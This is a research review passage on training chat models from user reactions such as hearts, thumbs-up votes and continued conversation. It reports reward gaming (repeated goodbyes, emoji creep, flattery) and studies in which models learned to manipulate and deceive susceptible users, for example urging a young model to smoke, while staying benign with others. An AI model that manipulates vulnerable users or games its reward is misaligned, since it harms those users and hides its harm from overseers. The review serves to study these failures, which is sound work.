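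The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In a study of Claude, Anthropic found that conversations about relationships were also unusually likely to distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The reward therefore had its largest effect in conversations where warm replies can be most harmful.

The assistant also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The paper reports visible reward gaming only in the aggressive version, which sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. But in one of its examples from the moderate version, the assistant answers a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting.

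Han and colleagues conclude that a developer can increase hearts while maintaining safety. Their figures give some reason for doubt, since the violation rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 12%, even at the lower weight. But it rose no further at the higher weight, and they report no margin of error, so the increase may be due to chance. They suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. This should stop the assistant from saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived, but it would stop a pleasant falsehood only if the helpfulness score could detect it.

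### Four biases in thumbs and continuation signals

A second Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion while developing AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters. The team trained other models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It found four biases that made these predictive models unsuitable for direct use as a training reward.

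| What users do | What a model of their reactions learns |
|---|---|
| They ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer | To prefer long answers to useful questions |
| They give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes | To prefer flattery |
| They rate some tasks, such as romantic role-play, more or less favourably than others, such as making images | To score the task instead of the reply |
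| They react to how the conversation has gone so far | To score the mood of earlier turns instead of the latest reply |

The end-of-chat bias also explains the goodbyes in the experiment with hearts, so it appeared in two products and two kinds of reaction. The bias between tasks is harder to notice because it can make a reward model look accurate. Suppose 90% of ratings for role-play are positive, but only 60% of ratings for images are. A model that identifies the task and ignores the reply will predict ratings fairly well, but it can't rank two replies to the same request.

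Of the eight versions that Meta released to the public, all but version 12 increased engagement. On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, and those who engaged were 2.9% less active. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

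The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The paper doesn't say how much version 12's reward depended on user reactions, but it cites the failure as a reason not to optimise for those reactions directly. Fixing the reward may not be enough. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply, apparently because the model was copying the style of earlier turns.

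The team now uses reactions only to help rank candidate replies. A model writes several replies to a prompt, the system scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Reactions still influence the model, but only by affecting which of the replies it already writes are used for training. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they ran about 10,000 training steps, which gave a small bias many chances to accumulate.

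For this ranking, the team kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation, which had performed most consistently. The ranking uses neither thumbs-down nor written complaints. A user who continues a conversation may be enjoying it, but may also be correcting a mistake or becoming more convinced of a delusion.

### Models that target susceptible users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

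This makes the harm hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. A sample that includes one or two will still look almost entirely harmless. Complaints won't reveal the harm either, because the manipulated users approve of the responses.

The experiment did not show which models would learn this or under what conditions. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small and medium-sized models in three of that experiment's simulated settings: therapy, general advice and political questions. Half the users in each setting were susceptible. One AI model played the user and scored satisfaction, and another scored how far each reply encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics.

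In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin. The trained assistant calls the idea "really smart and empowered" and says "Go for it!" The same assistant suggests healthier ways to relax to a tired new parent who is wary of smoking.

Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with model size), but more in general advice (0.81) and politics (0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like therapy. Once the assistant was told it was a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly more exploitative than smaller ones. The correlation approached the one in therapy only when the prompt also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and the user's writing style no longer hinted at it. Larger models seem to be better at heeding explicit warnings that a user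 is vulnerable, but also better at exploiting subtle hints of vulnerability.

Earlier safety training also mattered. Two models without it became about as exploitative in therapy as the smallest chat models, although chat models their own size showed little or no exploitation. But the models' replies before training on user reactions gave almost no indication of which ones would become harmful, and most standard safety benchmarks did no better. A developer who tests a model only before this training could therefore miss the problem.

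The training method may matter too. Williams and Carroll collected 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring, so a manipulative reply that the model wrote only once could enter the training data if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so the model mostly reinforced behaviour it already showed fairly often. They argue that this lets earlier safety training act as a buffer.

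### Why "not this" is not enough

Williams and Carroll used a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. This suits thumbs votes, since a user normally sees only one reply. For each labelled reply, KTO calculates how much more probable training has made it:

   d = log(probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

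It compares d with z, the average of d over the replies that the current model would write. Apart from weights that can balance the two kinds of label, the loss is

   good label: 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − z)))
   bad label: 1 / (1 + exp(k(z − d)))

where k is a positive constant. Training reduces the loss by raising d for good replies and lowering it for bad ones. The push is strongest when d is near z and fades as the gap grows, so KTO largely ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned. Such a label may be a careless click, but it may also be a rare warning of harm.

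Dispreference methods can train a model using only replies that people have rejected. A simple version lowers the probability of each rejected reply, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. But the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 100%, so the probability taken from a rejected reply goes to other replies, and the label doesn't specify which.

Suppose a user rejects a reply that gives the wrong drug dose, and training cuts the probability of that reply from 50% to 5%. If nothing else about the model changes, the other replies stay in the same proportion to one another.

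| Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong dose that the user rejected | 50% | 5% |
| A different wrong dose | 25% | 47.5% |
| A refusal to answer | 15% | 28.5% |
| The right dose | 10% | 19% |

The model is safer, because the combined probability of the two wrong doses falls from 75% to 52.5%, but its most likely answer is still wrong. In a real model, replies share parameters, so training might also make the other wrong dose less likely, or might make the right one less likely because its wording is almost identical.

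This is a problem for the view, defended in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, that judgments of what is wrong are the best basis for training. The problem is less serious when almost any replacement for the rejected response would be safer, as with instructions for making a weapon. But when the user needs a correct answer, someone has to identify one as well as reject wrong ones.

Training on both good and bad labels can work much better. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether people had preferred it. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from deliberate comparisons, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are likely to be noisier and less balanced.

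An AI agent that works on long tasks has even less to learn from, since its user may judge one finished result and move on. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that this verdict can reveal a fault without revealing a better way to do the task. In their method, the agent repeats the task several times in a saved copy of the workspace. It uses the user's verdict to write scoring criteria, scores its own attempts and learns from the differences. In tests on office and research tasks with simulated users, this produced larger gains than the other methods they tried. But the agent has to infer what the user wanted, so if a user rejected an accurate but unwelcome sales forecast, the agent might learn to write more agreeable ones.

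### Training on agreement across viewpoints

A developer could instead reward replies that people with opposing views approve of, which would reduce the influence of any one user's wish for agreement. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this for AI models that write Community Notes, and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note. The bridging formula would combine these predictions into a helpfulness score, and training would make the AI model more likely to write high-scoring notes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which don't require agreement between people with opposing views.

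Li and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and they warned that it could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. If both camps find such a note convincing, a bridging rule offers no protection, because there is no disagreement for it to detect. Li and colleagues also expected a simple version to produce bland notes that nobody minds.

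X has since put part of the idea into practice, with humans still doing all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI writer, which uses a version of Grok further trained on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of raters' judgments.

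The system also uses disapproval directly. It checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes any that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, and the calculation accounts for the raters' viewpoints. But the system could still delete a correct note if its first few readers happen to dislike it.

These results don't show how much the extra training helped, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model, several filters and a model that chooses which posts to write about. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit notes from both versions of Grok, which would allow a direct comparison, but the paper reports only combined results.

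An AI writer can win approval across viewpoints without such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) gave their writer only instructions and search tools. It published 1,614 notes on X over three months, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all judged the AI notes more helpful on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points among neutral raters and smallest among right-leaning raters.

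The notes that raters prefer may still not be more accurate. Raters who criticised a note could say why, and they marked AI notes as biased or badly sourced less often than human notes. But they marked both as incorrect about equally often (24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, not a significant difference). The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to lie in tone and sourcing. Li and Bakker also checked the cited websites against outside ratings of factual reporting. The AI's sources scored 3.48 out of 5 and the humans' sources scored 3.21. These scores cover only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the humans', and a note can misreport a reliable source.

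The most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers 31,464 AI notes, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. In this case, disapproval reflected an understanding of what the post meant to its readers, which the AI lacked, but it was evidence of wasted time more than of harm.

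### Harm measured apart from approval

The studies differ in whether their measure of success could have revealed harm that people approved of.

| Study | Reactions used in training | Measure separate from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Real users' hearts | Safety violations on test prompts |
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Real users' thumbs-up votes and continued conversations, for ranking only | Safety checks before release, but the published results mainly concern engagement, style and ability |
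| Williams and Carroll | Simulated users' feedback | Manipulative and deceptive behaviour |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Simulated users' satisfaction | A second AI model's score for harmful replies |
| Miller and colleagues | Community Notes ratings | None |
| Li and Bakker | None | Outside ratings of the cited websites |

Eshuijs and colleagues show most clearly why a separate measure is necessary. In the therapy setting, three models of different sizes from the same family ended training with similar satisfaction scores. The smallest of the three became more exploitative than still smaller models that had lower satisfaction scores, while the other two remained much safer. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer any one of the three.

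Among the replies to susceptible users, only some of those with the highest satisfaction scores encouraged harmful behaviour. In both advice settings, asking the user a question tended to raise satisfaction, so a model could please people without endorsing a bad plan. This suggests that training on user reactions need not cause harm if another part of the reward excludes harmful ways of pleasing people.

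The harm scores were themselves judgments of text. Three of the researchers rated 150 replies without seeing the AI judge's scores, and the judge agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other. However, it rated the advice as less harmful on average than they did. And because the users were simulated, the study couldn't show whether the advice would lead real people to take up smoking or go back to drinking. Meta's experiment had real users, but its safety figures came from test prompts, so it can't show whether the people who gave more hearts were better or worse off.
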